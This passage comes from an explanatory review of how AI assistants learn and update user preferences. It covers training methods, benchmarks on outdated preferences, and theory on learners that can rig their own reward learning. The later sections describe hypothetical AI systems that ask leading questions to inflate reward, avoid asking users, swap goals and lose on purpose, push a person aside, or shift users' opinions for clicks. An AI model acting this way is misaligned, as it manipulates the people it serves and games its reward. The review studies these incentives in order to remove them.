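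How much the long-term vectors contributed is unclear. After 60 sessions, their average length was 0.0033. If the card vectors are about 1 in length, as embeddings often are, the long-term bonus changes a card's relevance, measured as a probability, by less than 1%. Users with similar preferences had only slightly more similar vectors, with a correlation of 0.04. In a smaller test with a stronger chat model, the full system completed about 111 of 150 tasks and the version with no vectors about 105, a difference that chance could easily produce.

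### Why one follow-up is ambiguous

Suppose the assistant explains heat pumps to Ruth in three sentences and she replies, "Can you go over the compressor again?" She may have found the answer too brief, in which case the assistant should revise its estimate of the length she likes. She may have spotted a mistake, in which case the assistant should correct the answer and leave its estimate of her preferences unchanged. Or she may have liked the answer and now want to know about compressors, which is a new request.

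Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort users' messages from the WildChat collection. Excluding opening requests, 55% of the messages were new requests, 36% were further attempts with some feedback, 7% repeated a request without adding anything, and 2% were praise. This method can misclassify messages because it counts a heavily reworded question as a new request, although people also reword questions when an answer has failed them.

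The g term in VARS handles only part of this problem. It depends on how closely the cards matched Ruth's question, so "that's incorrect" has the same effect whether she means the physics or the length. Comparing topics doesn't help much, because a question about compressors is similar to one about heat pumps in all three cases.

### Learning from real conversations

Jin and colleagues use follow-ups to train the model's weights. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has two versions. In the first, when a user asks for a change in a follow-up, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. The second version covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request. A reward model then scores them using a short description of the user that a language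 model wrote from that person's past conversations. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

Training on these pairs uses the choice formula from the previous section, with a score based on the model's own probabilities:

score of an answer = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the number β controls how strongly the model responds to the pairs. Because the user's description is part of the input, the same weights can serve every user. If Ruth's tastes change, the system can rewrite her description without retraining the model.

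The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked another language model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, given the request and what was known about the user. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons. The first version, trained on rewrites, won 52.0%, and the second won 51.3%. A control model, trained on rewrites made without seeing the user's follow-up, won 46.3%. About 14 of the 20 points gained by the first version therefore came from learning to write generally better answers, and about 6 from what users had said. Also giving the two versions the description of the user when they answered raised their win rates to 54.9% and 52.5%. Ten people who each judged 50 exchanges preferred the trained models to the untrained one about 73% of the time.

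When feedback was not filtered for quality, the first version's gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter removed harmful or contradictory feedback. Jin and colleagues also count feedback that goes against common expectations as noise, so filtering may discard some unusual but genuine preferences.

The users in WildChat were talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its replies with ones written by Llama and kept the users' messages. The model therefore learned from complaints paired with answers that the users had never seen. The researchers expect larger gains from a system that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they did not test one. Such a system's replies would also influence the follow-ups it learned from.

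### Filling in missing feedback

Ratings are scarce, so a system that learns only from them learns nothing from most of its conversations. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the missing ratings. It gives each user a personal embedding, which takes up the space of ten tokens (word pieces) at the start of the prompt.

When a user leaves a written comment and a score, COPE first adjusts that person's embedding so that the model would have been more likely to predict the comment. If Ruth writes "too long", her embedding has to carry some information about length. Next, the model practises predicting her score. On a scale with a maximum of 10, a prediction of 7 when the true score is 8 earns 0.9, and an exact prediction earns 2. Finally, COPE trains the model to write better answers, using this reward:

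reward = completion × personal fit

Completion is 1 if a separate model judges that the answer does what the user asked, and 0 otherwise. Personal fit is the user's score or, when there is none, the model's prediction of it. Because the two are multiplied, a short answer that leaves out an essential step scores 0 overall, however much Ruth might like it. If they were added, a good enough style could make up for the missing step.

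Cao and colleagues tested COPE with 256 simulated users, who gave feedback after 25%, 50% or 75% of answers. With feedback after 50% of answers, the average reward on new tasks rose from 2.36 out of 10 before training to 4.69. A model with similar training but an ordinary written profile instead of embeddings scored 4.47, so most of this gain did not depend on the embeddings. Adding retrieved past exchanges raised COPE's score to 5.23 and the other model's to 4.83.

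The predicted scores are a weak point. The model's predictions matched the user's judgment of which of two answers was better 73% of the time, excluding ties. When users give feedback only a quarter of the time, predictions supply the rest of the personal scores, so a mistaken estimate of someone's taste can shape the model until that person next gives feedback. The embeddings adapted when the researchers changed the simulated users' preferences, although scores dropped at first when the change involved new subjects.

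### Directions in a model's activations

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, deal with ambiguous follow-ups by averaging over many of them. Their method does not try to work out what any single message meant. It compares the model's activations for its first reply in a conversation, h_first, with those for a reply after the user has asked for changes, h_revised:

v = average over conversations of (h_revised − h_first)

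If Ruth asks for a correction in one conversation, a shorter answer in the next and a new topic in a third, the differences will point in various directions. If she repeatedly asks for shorter answers, that direction will remain in the average. When the model answers her next question, the system adds α × v to the model's activations, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, and the prompt doesn't need to mention her preferences.

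If errors are unrelated across conversations, averaging over 60 conversations would reduce the noise to about 13% of its size in one conversation, since 1/√60 is about 0.13. Averaging would not remove patterns the follow-ups share for other reasons, such as the tendency of revised answers to be more specific.

The researchers created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and gave each one 60 conversations. A language model playing the same user then judged pairs of answers on new topics, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With one model, the best setting raised the rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that would normally mean winning about 80% of direct comparisons. But in a test with five of the users, a user's own direction beat other users' directions by only 32 to 72 points, depending on the setting, so much of the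 benefit may have come from changes that most of these users would have liked. Reversing a user's direction made the answers clearly worse, which shows that the direction did carry useful information.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector can't represent preferences that depend on the task, and that a user's preferred direction may lead towards flattery or unjustified confidence. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, and developers may have to recalculate the directions whenever they update the model.

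In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use separate directions for five kinds of preference, including timing, communication style and how much the assistant may do without asking. Their assistant adjusts these on the user's own device, using simple feedback. In a 34-person study, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions.

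### Choosing among ready-made styles

An assistant can also adapt to Ruth without learning anything new about her. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, train a small set of reusable styles and choose among them for each request. Each style is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on or off while the main model stays fixed. The four styles for ordinary questions are warm, impersonal, concise and thorough.

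To train the concise adapter, the system has it answer a question, and a critic model explains what to change and what to keep. The original model is given this criticism and a description of the style, which help it produce better probabilities for each next word, and the adapter learns to match them. If the critic finds nothing to change, the system skips the update. The criticism adds information that the instruction "be concise" lacks, such as whether a particular answer contains too much background or has already lost an essential step.

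A small program called a router selects one adapter, or combines two, based on each request. In comparisons judged by a language model, the full system matched the requested style better than plain written descriptions of the same styles did, with a win rate of 61.7% when ties counted as half. Combining adapters worked well for some pairs. The warm and concise mixture beat the concise adapter 72% of the time, but the warm and thorough mixture did no better than the thorough adapter alone.

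In a separate test with simulated students, the router chose between a tutor that explains and one that asks questions. Some students changed their preference partway through without saying so, and the router could switch style after their next reply. Students raised no objection in 76.7% of their replies, compared with 79.2% for an ideal router that was given the change in advance. The method can't represent a preference its designers did not include, but it has no personal vector that could go out of date.

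### Separating stable from situational preferences

When Ruth asked for a long explanation of a tax form, her assistant wrongly recorded that she prefers detail. VARS would have put most of that evening's effect into the session vector and then discarded that vector. This works if a temporary need ends with the session. If Ruth spent a week on her tax return, each session would move her long-term vector a little.

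Some preferences are permanent but apply only in certain situations. One simulated user in Hao and colleagues' tests wanted at most three sentences after the words "quick question" and a full step-by-step derivation for complex mathematics. An average of the two would suit neither case. Cards with conditions can represent both preferences, but the system must first encounter the situations where they apply. Over 20 sessions, this user revealed only 10 of their 43 preferences.

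*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into a personal reward model. For each of a person's past choices between two answers, a language model produces a numerical representation of the likely reason. The system replaces that representation with the nearest entry in a limited codebook shared by all users. Because the same few entries must describe many people's choices, they can hold little detail about any one occasion. The reward model then combines the person's entries with the current question to score possible answers, again using the choice formula.

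Unlike most tests of these methods, the EpiPersona test used choices by real people, none of whom had appeared in the training data. On one dataset, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, EpiPersona predicted 60.2% of choices correctly with the smaller of two language models and 58.5% with the larger. A model that did not account for who was choosing predicted 56.6% and 57.1% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. A related version of EpiPersona describes the person's likely preference in words. When the current question was unlike the person's earlier ones, this version's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 and 18 for two rival methods.

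## Benchmark tests of whether assistants notice changed preferences

Suppose Ruth, who has asked her assistant for short answers, tells it that she has enrolled on a course to become a heating engineer. A month later she asks again how a heat pump works. She has never withdrawn her request, but a three-sentence answer will probably no longer be enough. The assistant has to infer from the course that its note that she prefers short answers may be out of date.

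Early benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, mostly tested memory. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, which contains 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, across 20 topics. The preferences never changed, so a model could succeed by remembering and applying them. *Cupid* (2025) used 756 conversation histories to test preferences that depend on context. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) report in *HorizonBench* that PersonaMem spread its conversations over several dated sessions, and that models tested on its successor, PersonaMem-v2, were less accurate for changing preferences than for fixed ones. In tests like these, a model could make the same mistake either by forgetting the new information or by remembering it but failing to revise its estimate.

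### Facts that go out of date

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers tested each model in three ways, asking directly whether the user still cycles to work, requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and requesting a commuting plan for the week without mentioning bicycles or legs. The best model answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly. Models often found the newer message but didn't act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption when a request contained one.

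Common sense is almost enough to answer the question in that example, because someone with a broken leg can't cycle. Preferences are harder to infer from events. For example, Ruth could train as a heating engineer and still want three sentences.

Two other recent benchmarks, Memora and PERMA, do include changing preferences. Memora contains frequent revisions and deletions and penalises models that rely on obsolete memories. PERMA follows preferences that emerge or become more detailed as the user works through tasks. Li and colleagues compare both with their own benchmark, HorizonBench, which tests what happens when a life event replaces an established preference with a different one.

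### How HorizonBench works

Real chat logs don't record when or why a preference changed, so researchers can't use them to grade a model's answers. Li and colleagues instead used a program to set what a simulated user prefers and when that changes, then had language models write conversations to fit. The program links related preferences, so a single life event can change two to five of them together. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them.

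The benchmark has 4,245 five-option questions covering 360 simulated users. Each user's history spans six months and averages about 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book. About 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. About three-quarters of the conversations involve emotional support, storytelling or romantic chat, in line with a study of how people use AI companions, so the benchmark is less informative about assistants used for work.

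One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that she likes its comforting stories. Several life events follow, including a fire at the restaurant, and the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The five possible replies are a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, some quick tips and plain sympathy. All five suit the situation, but only the plan matches her current preference.

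Li and colleagues included the story because it matches her old preference. A model that picks it has probably used her earlier request without updating it, while picking the quick tips is a different kind of mistake. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% of them would be choices of the story. A higher share suggests that the model tends to rely on outdated information.

### What the 25 models chose

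For each of the 25 models in the main test, more than 25% of errors matched the user's old preference. The average share was 29.2%, and the highest was 37.8%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

Scores can fall below the guessing rate because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept the 9.4% that all five answered incorrectly. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, as well as many for which the most natural-sounding reply was correct. A model that ignores the history and picks the most natural-sounding reply will therefore do worse than one that picks at random.

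With a looser filter, which required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy was about 12 points higher and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. Because scores depend on the filter, the benchmark can't show how often an assistant would make such mistakes in ordinary use. It also compares models unevenly, because four of the five models used to filter the questions were among the 25 tested. Errors still favoured the old preference when the researchers left those four out.

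The models averaged 25.1% accuracy on changed preferences and only 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had little to do with change. The share of errors in which they chose the old preference depended on which model had written the conversations. It was 38.2% with OpenAI's o3, 25.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, so nearly all of the excess over 25% came from o3's conversations. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences varied less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three sets of conversations.

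Forgetting over a long history doesn't explain the whole problem. Li and colleagues also generated shorter histories, in which the user had last expressed the preference within the two weeks before the question. Accuracy on unchanged preferences was slightly higher than in a comparable set of long histories, but the accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points. In 47.7% of errors, the assistant chose the answer that matched the old preference.

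### Stating the change outright

Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, separately on 200 questions. They first cut each history down to the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
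|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, but stating the change added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, the researchers replaced this statement with a sentence in which the user mentioned clearing out an email inbox after the event. The inbox sentence made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra, so its gain probably came from learning about the change. The same sentence added 4.6 points for Gemini 4 Argon, so some of its 11-point gain may have come from the reminder of the event, or from chance.

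Later hints of the new preference also raised scores. When the life event was the only evidence of a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%. When a later conversation had also expressed the new preference, they scored 35.2% and 65.9%.

GPT-6 Astra answered about half the questions incorrectly even after the user had stated the change. The wording of the options may explain some of these errors. When the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked which preference it reflected, both models gave the intended answer about 82% of the time.

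Models scored lower when they answered from their own notes than when they read the conversations directly. Each model read the relevant conversations, wrote notes with an instruction to record any changed preference, and then answered from the notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% this way, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%. In a separate test, a keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Keyword search may miss these conversations because, for example, a message about a new job can have few words in common with a later request for encouragement.

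All these scores depend on the program's choice of correct answer. To check those choices, the researchers showed three people the user's old preference and messages about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user would now have. Across 60 questions, a majority agreed with the program on 86.7%, and all three people did on 70%. These disagreements explain little of the models' low scores, since the 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the program. However, the people had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference was in question and did not have to find the event in six months of conversation.

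### How often people's preferences change

How readily an assistant should infer a change depends on how often events change what people want. Li and colleagues collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after the experience.

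The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that criterion, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Requiring a move of only two points raises the share to 45.7%, and requiring four lowers it to 6.6%. The calculation leaves out postponed and cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings fluctuate when the event doesn't happen. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other people's preferences may change more or less often.

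In the events that met the criterion, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved by three points or more. About 8% of all the ratings (17.5% × 2.6/6) therefore moved that much during one of these events. If Ruth's assistant dropped a stored preference whenever she mentioned something new in her life, it would usually be wrong.

In HorizonBench, by contrast, more than half of the questions concern changed preferences, although its program changes preferences after 15% of life events, a rate based on the human data. A cautious model that kept old preferences until the user withdrew them could do badly on those questions and still serve many real people well. However, the program designs its events to imply particular changes, so they may be stronger evidence than a planned outing. Caution also can't explain the low scores on preferences that stayed the same.

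Another weakness of the simulated users is that the program gives each one a definite preference at every moment, whereas a real person may be undecided or may want different things on different days. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses more varied simulated users. Some signal a change openly, others give no sign of it, and some changes are subtle enough that the old preference remains valid. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) instead tests 54 models on records of real users' daily lives, with five levels of information about each user. Such records don't normally show when or why a preference changed.

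### Implied changes and the effect of framing

A late-2026 study that tested nine models on 27,720 items found a much wider gap between models and people, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study. When users stated that a preference had changed, the models were almost always right. When an event only implied the change, they were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The summary does not explain how the researchers wrote the items or chose the people, so these figures are harder to assess than those from HorizonBench.

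In their written reasoning, the models sometimes correctly inferred what an event meant for the user, but those that did were no more likely to choose the matching answer. Chao and colleagues found a similar gap between retrieving new evidence and acting on it. The difficulty may extend beyond preferences. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker cancels something they had implied. For example, "some of the guests have left" suggests that others remain, until the speaker adds that all of them have left. Models did worse than people at this too.

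Barlark reports that accuracy in the study of nine models rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. If that result holds up, HorizonBench, which uses multiple-choice questions, may underestimate how well the models it tests would do in ordinary conversation. But the format is unlikely to be the only cause of failure. Two of the three kinds of question in STALE are requests for practical help, and even the best model got almost half of the benchmark's questions wrong.

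The conversational framing also led the models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a related error, in which assistants use what they have learned about someone to contest or redirect a new instruction. An assistant that became better at picking up hints might correctly guess that most trainee heating engineers want more detail, and then give Ruth a long answer even though she had just asked for three sentences.

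## Mathematical results on learners that can steer what they learn

The benchmarks in the previous section had fixed answer keys, so a model could not gain by influencing what counted as correct. An assistant that learns about Ruth while talking to her can influence what counts as correct by choosing what to ask. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when such a learner can gain by steering what it learns. Their theorems concern ideal learners that know the relevant probabilities and always take the best available action.

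### Which parent to ask

In the paper's main example, a child deciding between banking and medicine asks one parent for advice and treats the answer as final. The child can choose which parent to ask, but not what the parent answers. If the parent says "banker", the child's goal becomes succeeding as a banker, which brings a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the goal becomes succeeding as a doctor, which brings a reward of 1 because the paper assumes medicine is harder.

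| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Expected reward from asking mother | Expected reward from asking father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The parents answer independently, each with even odds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

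If both parents would say "banker" or both would say "doctor", the learner can find out which by asking either parent. This learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't alter.

If the child knows how the parents disagree, then choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. A child who maximises reward will ask the mother. This process is riggable, because the learner's actions can push the expected result in a chosen direction.

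If the parents' answers are independent, the chance of becoming a banker is one-half whichever parent the child asks. The child can't shift the odds, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because half the time the parents would give different answers, and the child's career then depends on which parent the child asks.

### The formal definitions

Let h be a complete history of what the learner did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | world) exists such that, for every R and h:

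P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | h)

In other words, the learner uses its history only to work out which world it is in, and the rule then determines what to pursue there. No such rule exists for the child whose parents answer independently. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who hears from the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who hears from the father becomes certain of medicine, so the rule would have to assign both careers to the same world.

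A process is unriggable if the following average is the same for every policy the learner could follow, from any point in the interaction onwards:

expected reward function = sum over h of P(h | policy) × [sum over R of P(R | h) × R]

For the child, this average is p × (banker reward) + (1 − p) × (doctor reward), where p is the chance of hearing "banker". The process is unriggable if p is the same for both parents.

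Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Suppose the child knows that the parents agree and gives each career a 50% chance of being the right one. Asking will move each career's probability to 100% or 0%, with equal chance, so its expected value is still 50%. More generally, when someone updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the average of their possible future beliefs equals their present belief, whatever evidence they choose and however much of it they collect. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, calls this conservation of expected evidence. When the parents answer independently, the average stays fixed only because both parents have the same odds. If the father were 60% likely to say "banker", the process would be riggable.

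### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that a fixed average is weak protection. A coin flip decides which side an agent will play. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals while leaving the sides unchanged. Each goal still has a probability of one-half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the goals and then plays to lose. The average depends only on how likely each goal is, whereas the agent's success depends on which side it plays under each goal.

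The paper also proves a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour. This may require including worlds that could never occur and reward functions that nobody intended. For the child whose parents answer independently, the matching process assigns 1.5 × (banker reward) − 0.5 × (doctor reward) to the world where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards to the worlds where they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the world where the father agrees or the one where he disagrees, and the average of the rewards assigned to those two worlds is the banker reward.

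So the theorem doesn't solve the problem in the chess example, because it implies that some uninfluenceable process also leads an agent to swap goals and lose on purpose. The designer must make the result depend on facts and also choose a sensible rule for turning those facts into goals.

Riggable processes can lead a learner to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows. Judged as a banker, the child would get 9 by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Judged as a doctor, the child would get 0 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while the father's leads to a reward of 1 as a doctor.

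Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind when it follows its best policy. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be reassigned so that the best policy accepts one. Whether a particular riggable learner accepts such a loss depends on its rewards.

### Wording a question

An assistant can choose how to phrase a question as well as whom to ask. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for admitting forum users who know a password. The process is unriggable if the bot can send only one fixed message, which asks for the password. But a bot that can send any message can tell every user the password and then admit them all.

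Suppose Ruth's assistant receives a reward of 10 if it concludes that she likes detailed answers, which lead to long conversations, and 1 if it concludes that she likes short ones. It can ask a leading question, "You'd like me to be thorough, wouldn't you?", or a neutral one, "Do you prefer long or short answers?" Of 100 people like Ruth, 30 prefer detailed answers and 70 prefer short ones, and they reply as follows.

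| | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| People who want detail and ask for it | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| People who want brevity but ask for detail | 50 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Expected reward if the assistant believes every reply | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Chance that someone who asks for detail really wants it | 37.5% | 90% |

If the assistant takes replies at face value, the process is riggable and the leading question yields more than twice as much as the neutral one. Applying Bayes' rule with the correct reply rates removes this advantage. In response to the leading question, 80 people in 100 would ask for detail, but each such reply raises the estimate only to 37.5%. The other 20 replies lower it to zero, so the average stays at 30%. The neutral question also leaves the average at 30%, but it reveals much more about each person.

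The assistant needs to know the first two rows of the table. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that the designer has to supply this link between wishes and replies because the learner can't get it from its data. If the designer gets it wrong, the learner may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with the right link, the learner has an incentive to gather information, and the paper warns that it might do so by interrogating the user forcefully.

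### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy. Ruth's assistant could aim for whatever she would have said in reply to the neutral question. It could still ask the leading question, but would treat her reply only as evidence of how she would have answered the neutral one.

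The researchers tested the idea in a grid of 12 squares. The learner starts one step from the father and two from the mother, with money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the learner's reward. A learner that has asked neither parent has an even mixture of the two goals. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the correct goal is always the one she would name. The researchers trained both kinds of learner by trial and error, 1,000 times in each situation.

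| What the learner knows | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
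| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Only hearing an answer changes the ordinary learner's goal, so it walks over to hear the mother say "banker" even when it knows she will. If it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them, because the money is worth 5 under its mixed goal and asking would leave it with a goal worth only 1. An assistant that could predict Ruth's request for short answers might likewise do best by never raising the subject.

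The counterfactual learner's advantage is partly built in, because the researchers graded both learners by the mother's answer, which the default policy had already made the standard. In a real application, someone must choose the default policy, and the learner must predict what would have happened under it. Everitt and colleagues note that the learner may also ignore a real change of mind that would not have occurred under the default. Suppose Ruth enrolled on her heating course because of an article the assistant showed her. If the default policy would not have shown her that article, the assistant would keep serving the preferences she would have had without enrolling.

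Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with human oversight. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance.

### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

An uninfluenceable learning process prevents a system from rigging what it learns, but the system may still have an incentive to manipulate the person. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile. The agent has no learning to rig, but it would still gain by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. An assistant with the fixed goal of getting clicks from Ruth has a similar incentive to change her.

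Incentives of this sort show up in a causal influence diagram, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use to analyse a recommender. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for relevant parts of the world. Arrows run from causes to effects:

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

posts shown → clicks

Suppose a system could choose how its decision affects a variable X separately from how the decision affects everything else. The paper says the system has an instrumental control incentive over X if that choice would change its expected reward under every optimal policy. It proves that such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. Opinions lie on such a path here, so the recommender may gain by changing them, for example by making users more emotional and therefore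 more predictable.

The incentive cannot exist without a path, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that the incentive could exist, not how strong it is. *MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a method for training myopic agents. These agents can have a control incentive over the current state and reward but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have incentives over all of them.

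Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommender's reward to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. It would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks, so changing those opinions would bring no reward. The model must predict what the user would click if their opinions had not changed. One way to achieve this is to train it on posts that users saw one at a time.

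### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this suggestion into a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify the right ones. The method leaves the delicate part, Z, out of the reward and instead blocks the system from profiting through it:

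score of action a = expected reward if the system does a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action

In their simplest test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short path. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and calculated every score as if the person never moved. Pushing the person then has no value, so the agent takes the long path.

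The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. A penalty for barging would also have worked here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

The researchers also tested the method in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, since a good service may fairly win loyalty. They estimated the undisturbed preferences in three ways: by freezing them at their starting values, by assuming that each user's interest in their favourite topic grows slightly at every step, and by simulating the effect of random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in preferences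 without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift later. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were random.

### Change without an incentive

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) shows how cutting the path can change what a system recommends. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with a probability of 50%. They click a first panda post with a probability of 40%, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. A system that maximises real clicks will show pandas. A system that uses the user's original opinions instead gives every panda post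 a 40% chance of a click, calculates an average of about 0.66 clicks from five of them, and shows cats.

But posts still affect opinions. If every available post changes the user's opinions, they will change whatever the system picks. The change can also be systematic. Armstrong and Gorman argue that when a protected variable is correlated with something that still earns reward, a system can behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose. Suppose Ruth, who is mildly curious about housing, already clicks angry articles more often than sober ones. An assistant that is rewarded only for the clicks her original self would make will still choose the angry articles, and months of reading them may change her.

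The inventors of the diagram method accepted this point and added "instrumental" to the name of their incentive to make clear that it excludes side effects. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate "impact incentive", which covers influence on a variable whether that influence helps the system earn reward or is only a by-product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also adopts a broader definition to include side effects.

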